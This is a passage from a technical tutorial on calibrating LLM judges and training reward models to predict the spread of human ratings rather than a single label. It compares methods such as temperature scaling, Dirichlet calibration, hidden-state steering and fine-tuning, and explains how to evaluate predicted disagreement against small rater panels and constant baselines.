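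These probabilities are usually too concentrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes judges read this way as overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options. Chen and colleagues point out that most training maximises the probability of a single desired output. This is a plausible explanation for the concentration, because a model rewarded only for matching one person's answer does best by always giving the most popular one, but they don't test it.

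*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that asking the judge to reason in writing before it gives a rating can make the distribution even narrower. Once the reasoning supports a 4, the next token is almost certain to be a 4. A developer could generate several chains of reasoning and count how often each rating comes up, but *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) got slightly worse predictions from 30 chains than from the logits alone.

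Some LLM judges also use the scale differently from people. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports that LLM judges rating translation quality on a 0–6 scale mostly chose highly positive labels, while human judges did not.

### Rescaling the outputs

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 4$, the probabilities in the example become 7%, 8%, 14%, 48% and 23%. Dividing the logits never changes their order, so no temperature can make 2 the most likely rating, even if most people gave a 2.

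Developers often choose the temperature $T$ by minimising the log score on majority labels, which gives too little smoothing. A 60/40 split gets the same label as a unanimous vote, so if the model's first choice always matches the majority's, the log score keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured this effect with small image and language models. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a temperature fitted to the full human distributions was 1.3 to 3.5 times as high as one fitted to majority labels. It also improved the Brier score against those distributions, by an average of 0.079 on ChaosNLI but only 0.003 on photographs, where people rarely disagree. Part of the difference may come from the loss, because Dogah fitted one temperature with the Brier score and the other with the log score.

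Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It computes new probabilities $\tilde p$ from the judge's probabilities $p$:

$$\tilde p_j \propto \exp\Big(b_j + \sum_k W_{jk}\log p_k\Big).$$

For a five-point scale this has 30 adjustable numbers, 25 in $W$ and five in $b$. Raising $b_2$ makes a rating of 2 more likely for every item, which corrects a judge that seldom uses it. (Temperature scaling is the special case where $b$ is zero and $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.)

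The difference between calibration methods is large when most people give the same rating. About 85% of SummEval's expert ratings for factual consistency are 5s. On this criterion, Lyu and colleagues found that the uncalibrated judge had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.772 from the human ratings. Temperature scaling lowered the distance to 0.622, and Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 0.209.

Calibrators should take log-probabilities as input, because an overconfident judge gives unlikely ratings probabilities so close to zero that they are hard to distinguish. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 differ by less than 0.0001, but their logarithms are −9.2 and −13.8. When Lyu and colleagues gave a calibrator called NAPHA log-probabilities instead of probabilities, its average distance fell from 0.449 to 0.396.

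Fine-tuning is often impractical or impossible when a developer can reach the judge only through a company's interface, so rescaling may be the only choice. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recommends calibration in this situation.

### Training a new head on frozen features

A calibrator can't distinguish two responses with the same rating logits, even if one is a plain answer and the other a divisive joke. The judge's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits, may contain that information. In Qwen2.5-7B this list has 3,584 entries. The developer can feed it to a new output layer, or head:

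$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $A$ has one row for each rating. For five ratings, the head has 17,925 adjustable numbers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the developer can compute each hidden state once, store it and train the head quickly. With cross-entropy, this training problem has no local minima, so a bad starting point can't trap it.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a simple head of this kind, with a single output for the judge's confidence. The researchers trained it on 4,000 examples, half from tests of correctness and half from a preference dataset, using squared error as one of two losses. One output is enough for a yes/no label, but a rating scale needs one output per rating and a loss such as cross-entropy or the RPS.

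A linear head can use only information that a weighted sum of the features can extract. It also replaces the layer that produced the rating tokens, so it starts without what the judge had learned about the meaning of the ratings. The quantile and diffusion reward models also use new output layers on frozen language models.

### Correcting a hidden layer

Lyu and colleagues keep the judge's original output layer and change the hidden state on its way there. A language model processes its input in a series of blocks, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Their method, Human-Residual Steering (HRS), adds a correction after one of these blocks, usually about four fifths of the way through:

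$$h' = h + s\,V a(x), \qquad a(x) = W\phi(x) + c.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and $V$ usually contains eight directions. The coefficients $a(x)$ determine how far to move item $x$ in each direction, and $s$ scales the whole correction. The input $\phi(x)$ combines the hidden state with the judge's original rating logits. The later blocks process the corrected state as usual and produce new rating logits.

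Training backpropagates through the later blocks but updates only $V$, $W$ and $c$, which contain at most about 115,000 parameters. The loss is the RPS for ordered ratings and cross-entropy for unordered categories, plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Lyu and colleagues choose $s$ afterwards on a validation set.

To test whether such a correction could work, they first calculated one for each test item from its human ratings. This lowered the average Jensen–Shannon distance on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.565 to 0.179. Restricting the corrections to eight shared directions gave 0.241. These figures show what a correction could achieve if the human ratings were already known. They are also less surprising than they look, because the correction can change thousands of numbers to set only three to six logits.

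HRS starts training from the directions calculated this way, but they may not be necessary. On HelpSteer2, starting from random directions gave a distance of 0.429, compared with 0.433 for the calculated ones.

### How the methods compare

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on 14 benchmarks from eight datasets. Eleven use ordered ratings, including summary quality, conversation quality and helpfulness, and three use unordered categories. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B were:

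| Method | What it adjusts | Mean Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated judge | Nothing | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | One number | 0.476 |
| Linear mapping | One distribution for each label the judge can choose | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 30 numbers on a five-point scale | 0.377 |
| HRS | Up to 115,000 numbers | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.1 million numbers | 0.338 |

HRS beat every output calibrator on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, and fine-tuning beat HRS on 13. Fine-tuning used about 88 times as many trainable numbers. The results with other judges were similar:

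| Judge | Benchmarks | Untreated | Best calibration | HRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 0.490 | 0.387 | 0.367 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14 | 0.555 | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.551 | 0.356 | 0.336 |

Across all four judges, HRS did better than the best calibrator in 46 of 52 comparisons, 37 of them statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues picked that calibrator separately for each benchmark after seeing the test scores, which favours calibration.

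The linear mapping achieved about four fifths of HRS's improvement on Qwen2.5-7B. It uses only the judge's first-choice label and predicts the average human distribution for items with that label, so it can make only five different predictions on a five-point scale. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how people use the scale in general, rather than which responses they disagree about.

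The Jensen–Shannon distance can favour overly concentrated predictions when each item has few raters, as is the case in most of these benchmarks. ChaosNLI is a better test because it has 100 raters per item. The methods ranked in the same order there, with 0.214 for Dirichlet calibration, 0.198 for HRS and 0.184 for fine-tuning. But in one of the training runs, Dirichlet calibration had a lower KL divergence than HRS on eight of the 14 benchmarks. Dirichlet calibration trains on the log score, which gives a large penalty when a model assigns very low probability to a rating that a minority chose, so it may suit a developer who cares about rare ratings.

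It is also unclear whether HRS needs to correct a hidden layer. The calibrators receive only the judge's output, while HRS also uses the hidden state, so its advantage could come from that extra information. A linear head on the same hidden state would be a good test of this, but Lyu and colleagues don't include one among their calibrators.

With only 100 training items, no method was consistently best. Dirichlet calibration had the lowest RPS on FLASK, a set of responses rated on particular skills, at 0.557, compared with 0.566 for HRS and 0.575 for fine-tuning. HRS had the lowest RPS on the coherence of summaries, at 0.576, compared with 0.602 for fine-tuning and 0.611 for Dirichlet calibration. Each method also had a full validation set, so the total number of labelled items was higher than 100.

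None of the methods transferred well to new criteria. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one benchmark and tested it on another, using seven benchmarks with five-point scales. The average RPS was 0.732 for Dirichlet calibration, 0.786 for fine-tuning and 0.850 for HRS. Training on the benchmark itself gave scores between 0.450 and 0.489. A developer who adds a new criterion should therefore expect to collect new ratings for it.

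HRS saves more storage than time. Training it on HelpSteer2 took about 189 minutes, including two hours to calculate the starting directions, compared with about 223 minutes for fine-tuning. HRS also has to run the later blocks twice for each prediction. Each correction takes little storage, so a developer who wants separate versions for many criteria can store one for each and switch between them.

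Each trained method worsened between 71% and 84% of the predictions on the quarter of HelpSteer2 items where the untreated judge had the best RPS. Some of this is unavoidable. If a judge gives a 5 with certainty and all three raters also give a 5, its score is perfect. A forecast that 10% of the population would disagree scores worse on those three ratings, even if it is correct.

### Fine-tuning towards the worst plausible target

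Chen and colleagues released no code for the method in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, so the fine-tuning result in the table comes from Lyu and colleagues' own version. That version uses LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each.

Besides adding cross-entropy on the majority label to the KL divergence, Chen and colleagues train against a less favourable version of each histogram, because a few raters may not represent the population. Let $q$ be the histogram, $p$ the model's prediction and $r$ the majority label, which is 1 for the most common rating and 0 for the others. For each item:

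1. Start with the target $q' = q$.
2. Move $q'$ a step of size 0.05 in the direction that increases its KL divergence from $p$ fastest.
3. Replace the result with the nearest valid distribution within a distance of 0.25 from $q$.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 five times in total.
5. Update the model to reduce $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(r, p)$, with $\alpha = 0.8$.

If people split 60/40 and the model predicts 90/10, the first step moves the target to about 56/44 and the last step leaves it at 42/58. This final target reverses the actual majority, but it corrects the model's overconfident prediction more strongly.

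When the prediction already equals the histogram, no direction increases the divergence faster than any other, so the procedure leaves the target unchanged. With KL divergence alone, it therefore doesn't stop a model from memorising a histogram based on too few raters. Chen and colleagues made only two passes through the data, so some of the benefit may come from the stronger pull making the model learn faster.

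They tested the method on two sets of sentence pairs (SNLI and MNLI), on SummEval, and on MT-Bench, where people chose between two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives the KL divergence from the human ratings:

| Model and training | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untreated | 1.75 | 1.16 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
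| Qwen2.5-7B, untreated | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full method | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, training on majority labels alone removed most of the divergence, because much of it came from confident mistakes. The full method improved on this most for the sentence pairs, where it cut the remaining divergence by more than half.

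The SummEval results are less reliable because many of the crowd ratings are duplicates. Lyu and colleagues found that all five crowd ratings were copies of a single rating in 807 of the 1,600 records, and that the crowd's average ratings were unrelated to the experts'. They used only the three expert ratings. Chen and colleagues describe their data as containing both groups, so many of their histograms probably include one crowd rating counted five times.

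Removing the worst-case step raised the divergence on SummEval from 0.52 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.51 to 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. The increases on MNLI were smaller, at 0.02 and 0.06. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and several distances but don't mention a validation set separate from the test data, so the chosen settings may make the full method look somewhat better than it is.

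*Judging with Confidence* instead fine-tunes judges to write, as text, the probability that a person would prefer one response to another, meaning the share of people who would. With Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling lowered the squared error from 0.116 to 0.084. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each did worse, at 0.097. Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward did best, at 0.076, using 50,000 prompts with one vote each.

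The supervised loss may have done worse because it treats the written number as ordinary text, so when the target is 0.7, writing 0.6 is as wrong as writing 0.1. The votes came from a language model playing different characters, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods predict real people.

### The cost of adding the majority label

In Chen and colleagues' loss with $\alpha = 0.8$, the majority label reduces every minority share by a fifth. Without the worst-case step, the model therefore learns 68/32 from a 60/40 split. This can change decisions, because if 12% of people rate a response harmful, the model learns 9.6% and the response passes a filter that rejects anything above 10%.

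The worst-case step partly offsets the bias. When the model predicts 68/32, that step moves the target from 60/40 to about 55/45. With Chen and colleagues' settings, the prediction settles near 65/35 during training. The bias is also smaller with few raters if the model pools similar items. With five raters and a 60/40 population, the observed majority matches the population majority 68% of the time. The average majority label is then 0.68 instead of 1, and without the worst-case step the model learns about 62/38.

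The bias from the majority label may be hard to see in the experiments because a modest gain in stability can easily outweigh it. Even a full shift from 60/40 to 68/32 adds only 0.014 to the KL divergence. Removing the majority label left Qwen2.5-7B's divergence on MNLI unchanged at 0.23, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.26 to 0.33 on MNLI and from 0.51 to 0.58 on SummEval. A developer can avoid choosing between stability and lower bias by including the majority label early in training and then raising $\alpha$ to 1, or by recalibrating the finished model on individual ratings.

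### Whether the predicted mean improves

A developer who needs only the mean might still use a distributional loss if it predicted the mean more accurately. Cross-entropy and squared error lead to the same mean for a single item, so any advantage has to come from how the network learns and generalises across items.

Lyu and colleagues calculated the mean of each predicted distribution and compared it with the average human rating. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 11 ordered benchmarks were:

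| Method | Rank correlation | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated judge | 0.449 | 0.973 |
| SAJA, regression on the mean rating | 0.468 | 0.616 |
| HRS | 0.579 | 0.537 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.498 |

Training on distributions clearly improved predictions of the mean rating compared with no training. The comparison with SAJA, which predicts the mean rating from the judge's scores on a rubric, is less informative because SAJA had at most 1,500 labelled items, while HRS used the full training sets and the judge's hidden state. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the same network on the same ratings with squared error.

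Closer comparisons have had mixed results. Models trained with the sample-based CRPS reward of Park and colleagues ranked code running times better than models trained with a squared-error reward. But in tests by Seitzer and colleagues, models trained with Gaussian losses predicted the mean no better overall than models trained with plain squared error.

Distributional training doesn't clearly improve accuracy at predicting the majority label. On SummEval, Chen and colleagues' full method beat training on majority labels by 0.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.9 points with Llama-3.1-8B. With about 1,000 test items, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The preprint claims improved accuracy, but the published version, *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes it only as "competitive".

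A predicted distribution allows a better choice of score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mean of a judge's distribution consistently worked better as a score than its most likely rating. For example, two responses can share a most likely rating of 4 but have means of 3.9 and 3.2.

If the mean matters most, the developer can add squared error on the predicted mean to cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_y + \lambda\Big(\sum_k k\,p_k - y\Big)^2,$$

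where $y$ is one person's rating and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. Like the sum of cross-entropy and the RPS, this loss is still strictly proper.

### Common problems

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the probability is on one rating | The judge is overconfident, or its temperature was fitted to majority labels | Refit the temperature to individual ratings |
| The model predicts one rating too often on every kind of item | The judge uses the scale differently from people | Use Dirichlet calibration |
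| Divisive and uncontroversial responses get similar predictions | The calibrator receives only the rating logits | Train a head, a hidden-layer correction or the weights |
| Minority shares are consistently too low | The loss includes the majority label | Raise $\alpha$ to 1 late in training, or recalibrate |
| Predictions are good on training items and poor on new ones | The model has memorised small histograms | Stop earlier, train fewer parameters or smooth the targets |
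| Predictions are poor on a new criterion | People use the scale differently for that criterion | Collect new ratings and recalibrate |
| The mean improves slowly where the predicted spread is wide | A Gaussian loss divides the slope by the variance | Reweight the loss or use the CRPS |

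## Checking that the model has learned the spread

A distributional model predicts a spread for every response, even if it has learned nothing about which responses divide people. To check the spread, a developer needs ratings from several people on items that the model didn't see in training. The usual reward-model benchmarks record only which response is better, so a model can score well on them while predicting almost any spread.

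### Why accuracy misses a wrong spread

On RewardBench and similar benchmarks, a distributional model usually scores a response by the mean of its predicted distribution, so its accuracy depends only on which response has the larger predicted mean. Suppose ratings average 4 on a 1–5 scale for one response and 3 for another. One model predicts that every rater gives the first response a 4 and the second a 3. Another predicts only 1s and 5s, with 75% of raters giving the first response a 5 and 50% giving the second a 5. Both models pick the same winner and get the same accuracy, even though at least one of them predicts the wrong spread.

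Zhang and colleagues tested reward models for accuracy and for how well they detected disagreement, using 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured detection with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some of the models output only one score per response, so for these the researchers treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

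| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Squared error, aggregated labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Gaussian, loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability for each of five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

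The accuracies look low because Zhang and colleagues scored the models against every rater's label. If 70% of raters prefer one response, no model can get more than 70% on that pair. The Bradley–Terry model and the Gaussian model with the new loss differ by 0.1 points in accuracy on each dataset, but by 0.10 to 0.16 in AUROC. Training the single-score models on all the individual labels instead of aggregated ones didn't help them detect disagreement.

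Contested pairs, on which raters had significant preferences in both directions, make up about 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. If the test sets have the same shares, they contain only about 55 and 75 such pairs, and each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The single-score results in the table and the 0.549 are therefore consistent with guessing. The 0.615 and 0.648 are clearly better than chance, but models with these scores still make many mistakes.

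A small gap does not work as a signal of disagreement, partly because it also occurs when people are indifferent. The squared-error model's average gap on strongly contested pairs was 1.34 points, closer to the 1.57 on pairs with a clear winner than to the 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

The new Gaussian loss uses the strength of each preference. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and the difference between the values drawn for two responses determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and observed shares of these labels. The fixed thresholds set the scale of the spread, which can't be determined from winners alone. Zhang and colleagues also let the two values be correlated during training,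 and set the correlation using the share of ties.

LLM judges have a similar problem. A widely used judge prompt declared a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs (including the milder ones) and on 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues used their five-rating model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that has an LLM judge compare chatbots. Of the top 50 prompts, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21. A chatbot that refuses such prompts loses points even if half its users would want it to refuse.

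AUROC depends only on the order of the disagreement scores, so it doesn't show whether the predicted spread is the right size. A model could rank responses correctly by disagreement while predicting far too much of it for all of them.

### A test procedure

A fuller test has these steps:

1. Set aside items with several raters each, keeping all responses to the same prompt together. Otherwise the model may have trained on a near copy of a test item. Where a dataset had no official split, Lyu and colleagues used 60% of the items for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with related items grouped.
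2. Score the predictions against each individual rating with a proper scoring rule, such as the log score or the RPS, and average within each item.
3. Measure the distance between each prediction and the item's histogram.
4. Compare the predicted variance with the observed variance.
5. Repeat the steps for a baseline that gives every item the overall distribution of ratings.

The individual scores are the best basis for choosing between models. Since the entropy of people's ratings is the same for every model, the difference between two models' average log scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in their KL divergences, even with one rater per item. But the developer can't tell how good the better model is from its log score, because the entropy is unknown.

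To see whether a difference could be due to chance, Lyu and colleagues resample prompts rather than individual ratings. The developer draws a new test set of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two models. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual ratings would treat five opinions on one response as five independent tests of the model, which would make the interval too narrow.

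For the variance check, let $y_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s rating of item $i$, let $\bar y_i$ be the average rating of the item, and let $n_i$ be its number of raters. The observed variance is

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{n_i - 1}\sum_{j}(y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2.$$

Dividing by $n_i$ instead of $n_i - 1$ would understate disagreement. For the response that half of people rate 1 and half rate 5, the variance computed from three raters would average 2.67 instead of 4. A single $s_i^2$ is very noisy, so the developer sorts the items by predicted variance, divides them into about five groups, and compares the average predicted and observed variance in each group. With 200 items in a group, three raters per item and a true variance near 1, the average observed variance is accurate to about 0.07 if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped.

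It also helps to calculate the average squared distance between individual ratings and the predicted mean. If this matches the predicted variance but $s_i^2$ is much smaller, most of the predicted variance comes from error in the predicted mean rather than disagreement among raters. In the earlier example of correct and subtly wrong proofs, the predicted variance and the average squared distance are both 4, but $s_i^2$ is 0.

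*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* compares entropies instead of variances, but its check has drawbacks for ratings.

That 2024 paper averages the absolute difference between the entropy of the prediction and the entropy of the human histogram. With few raters, the histogram's entropy is too low on average. If 20% of people dissent, the true entropy is 0.50, but histograms from three raters average 0.31, so a correct model would look too uncertain. Entropy also ignores the order of the ratings, so an even split between 4 and 5 has the same entropy as one between 1 and 5.

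### The floor set by few raters

Even a perfect prediction won't match a small histogram. Suppose people split evenly on a yes/no question and five of them answer. The observed share of yes answers is 0 or 1 in 2 of 32 cases, 0.2 or 0.8 in 10, and 0.4 or 0.6 in 20. The correct prediction, 0.5, therefore misses the observed share by an average of

$$\frac{2}{32}\times 0.5 + \frac{10}{32}\times 0.3 + \frac{20}{32}\times 0.1 = 0.19.$$

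The floor falls slowly as the number of raters grows, and it is lower for less divided items:

| Raters per item | Average miss, 50/50 split | Average miss, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A miss of 0.20 could therefore be nearly perfect on evenly divided items with five raters and poor on the same items with 100.

Squared distance has a floor that the developer can estimate and subtract. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a "soft" Brier score, which is the sum of squared gaps between predicted and observed shares, averaged over items. If $p_k$ is the predicted share for category $k$, $q_k$ the true share and $\hat q_k$ the share among $n$ raters, then

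$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k (p_k - \hat q_k)^2 = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k q_k(1-q_k).$$

The last term is the floor, and $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_k \hat q_k(1-\hat q_k)$ estimates it without bias. The floor doesn't depend on the prediction, so having few raters makes every model look worse by the same amount and doesn't change their expected order.

Other distances have no such simple correction, but the developer can simulate how large the distance would be if the model's predictions were correct. For each item, they draw as many simulated ratings from the prediction as the item has real ones, then measure the distance between the prediction and their histogram. If the average distance to the real histograms is much larger than the average distance to the simulated ones, sampling error alone can't explain the difference.

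### Half a panel as a benchmark

If ten people rated each item, the developer can also divide them at random into two groups of five and check whether the model or the first group's histogram better predicts the second group's. Averaging over many random divisions makes the result less dependent on who landed in which group.

A model that matches the half-panel is about as good a guide to the population as five extra raters. It may still be imperfect, because both halves contain sampling error. On an evenly split yes/no question, the "yes" shares of two groups of five differ by 0.25 on average, while a perfect prediction differs from a group's share by 0.19.

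Squared distance allows a more exact comparison. A panel of $m$ people estimates a share $q$ with an average squared error of $q(1-q)/m$. Suppose that $q(1-q)$ averages 0.16 over the test items, that each item has ten raters, and that the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the raters' observed shares is 0.036. The raters' sampling error accounts for 0.16/10 = 0.016 of this, which leaves 0.020 for the model's own error. Since 0.16/0.020 = 8, the model estimates the shares as accurately as a new panel of eight people would. This number is more useful than the distance alone because a developer can compare the cost of the model with the cost of asking eight people.

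The half-panel needs smoothing under the log score, because its loss is otherwise infinite whenever someone in the second group gives a rating that nobody in the first group gave.

### The baseline every model should beat

Much of the improvement over an untrained judge can come from learning how people use the scale in general. The baseline in step 5 reflects only this general pattern, so it makes the same prediction for every item. Under a proper scoring rule, no other constant prediction has a lower expected loss, so a model that beats the baseline must have learned something about individual items. The developer should calculate the baseline from the training ratings, separately for each criterion.

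Predicting the same distribution for every item can be hard to beat. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, in which teams predicted label distributions for four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference between sentences. One of the organisers' baselines gave every test item the most common distribution in the training data, and it came eighth of 15 entries.

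The baseline's overall rank is inflated because teams that skipped a dataset received a random baseline's score for it. But the baseline also beat some complete submissions on individual datasets. On the sarcasm ratings, its average Wasserstein distance was 1.170, compared with 0.746 for the best system, and three systems did worse than the baseline, at 1.295, 1.393 and 1.451. On irony, measured by Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute gaps between predicted and observed shares), the baseline scored 0.518 and the best system 0.422, while two systems did worse than the baseline.

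*NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025), a later paper by one of the teams, compared five ways of giving a model information about the annotators. The five methods' distances on the sarcasm test data ranged from 1.171 to 1.193, so none beat the constant prediction's 1.170. None beat it on paraphrases either, although two did on irony. Without this baseline, a reader might think the ranking of the five methods was meaningful.

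The top three systems in the shared task, which did much better than the baseline, predicted each annotator's label and then combined the labels into a distribution. They had an advantage that many developers won't have, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in training, as Leonardelli and colleagues note. In two of the datasets, the same four people labelled everything, so a system could learn each person's habits. A model that has to predict the opinions of people outside its training data needs to be tested on new raters as well as new items.

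### Testing the diffusion model on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues checked their diffusion reward model, which generates a sample of scores for each response, against the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. They included the overall distribution as a baseline (lower is better throughout):

| Criterion and prediction | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
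| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

L1 is another name for Manhattan distance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance that Lyu and colleagues report. The diffusion model does better on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it does better on Wasserstein distance but worse on the other two, and Wang and colleagues don't discuss these worse results. They also compare the model with a single Gaussian for all items and with a point prediction. The point prediction's first two helpfulness figures, 1.032 and 0.254, are identical to the Gaussian's, which may be a copying error.

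The Wasserstein results are weaker evidence about spread than they seem, because this distance also rewards a model for predicting the right mean. Suppose half of all responses have a mean rating of 1 and half have a mean of 3, on a scale from 0 to 4. For each response, a third of people rate it one point below its mean, a third at the mean and a third one point above. Compare the overall distribution with a model that knows every mean but predicts no disagreement at all:

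| Prediction | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean, no spread | 0.67 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| Overall distribution | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The model with no spread wins on Wasserstein distance and loses on the other two measures, as the diffusion model does on correctness. The diffusion model may still predict some spread, but its lead could come from predicting which responses are better. A stronger baseline would take the overall spread of ratings around their item means and centre it on the model's predicted mean for each response. If the diffusion model beat that baseline, its predictions would have to capture some of the differences in spread between responses.

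Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model predicts separate clusters of ratings more often when people disagree. For helpfulness, it predicted separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. For correctness, the figures were 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

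This supports the claim that the model's output contains some information about disagreement, but the model detects disagreement only weakly. Since 43.49% of the responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, these rates imply that the model predicted clusters for about 45% of all responses, and that raters were two or more points apart on 53% of those, compared with 43% for responses picked at random. The rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.59, close to what Zhang and colleagues got from their Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, although the two tests define disagreement differently.

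Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct predictions. Three raters will often agree about a response that divides the population, so the low-disagreement group probably contains some divisive responses. But part of the association could come from the means, since responses with very high or very low averages leave little room for disagreement. Comparing responses with similar means would test this. For now, the results justify using the model to find responses that are more likely to be contested, but not treating its output as the share of people who would give each rating.

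### When the metric changes the winner

Two reasonable metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders, even when the developer knows the true shares. Suppose 4% of people find a response harmful, and one model predicts 0.1% while another predicts 9%. The first model has the smaller absolute error (3.9 percentage points against 5) and the better Brier score. But its KL divergence is 0.109, compared with 0.019 for the second, because the first model assigns almost no probability to an objection that 4% of people have. A developer who wants to catch rare objections should prefer the second model, and so should choose KL divergence as the metric before seeing the results.

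The score also depends on which items are tested. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that a model predicting about 0.5 for everything scores well on contested items, because the observed shares there are also near 0.5. With five raters, such a model reaches the floor of 0.19 on evenly split items and looks perfect, but its error on unanimous items is 0.5. The paper addresses this by also reporting whether the model ranks contested items above uncontested ones and whether its probabilities match the votes.

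Sarumi and colleagues compared five models for predicting individual annotators' labels and found that the best one changed with the metric. On the sarcasm development data, the model that combined annotators' labelling patterns with their demographics had the lowest average distance from the true labels. The model that combined labelling patterns with an annotator code had the highest F1 score, a measure of how well a model identifies each label, and the model that used only the code had the highest AUROC. The margins were small, with distances between 0.226 and 0.232. On the test data, the code-only model had the lowest distance, so the best model changed even under the same metric. Some of these changes are probably noise.

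A metric can also give a systematically wrong model the best score. The shared task's organisers dropped cross-entropy after Rizzi and colleagues found that it behaved counterintuitively, and chose Manhattan and Wasserstein distances instead. With few raters, both have the bias that makes the Wasserstein distance a poor training loss, so a model can score better by ignoring a minority. The irony data has about five raters per item, so if 10% of people would call a reply ironic, a model gets the best Manhattan score on average by predicting that nobody would.

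One team, PromotionGo, trained directly on this distance and tied for first place on irony, with 0.428 to the leader's 0.422. It also used extra training data and averaged several models, so the loss may not explain its success. Computing the log score of the same predictions against individual labels would show whether the system had learned to predict the minority's share or to leave it out.

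## Using the predicted distribution

Even if a reward model passes these checks and predicts the spread of ratings well, the spread has no direct effect on a policy trained in the usual way, because that policy depends only on the mean. To use the rest of the distribution, the developer has to score responses differently or leave some decisions to people.

### Why standard training uses only the mean

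Developers usually train a policy to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the same language model before this stage. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to a prompt, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the same for the reference policy. If $R$ is a rating drawn from the predicted distribution for $y$, and $\mu(y)$ is its mean, the objective is

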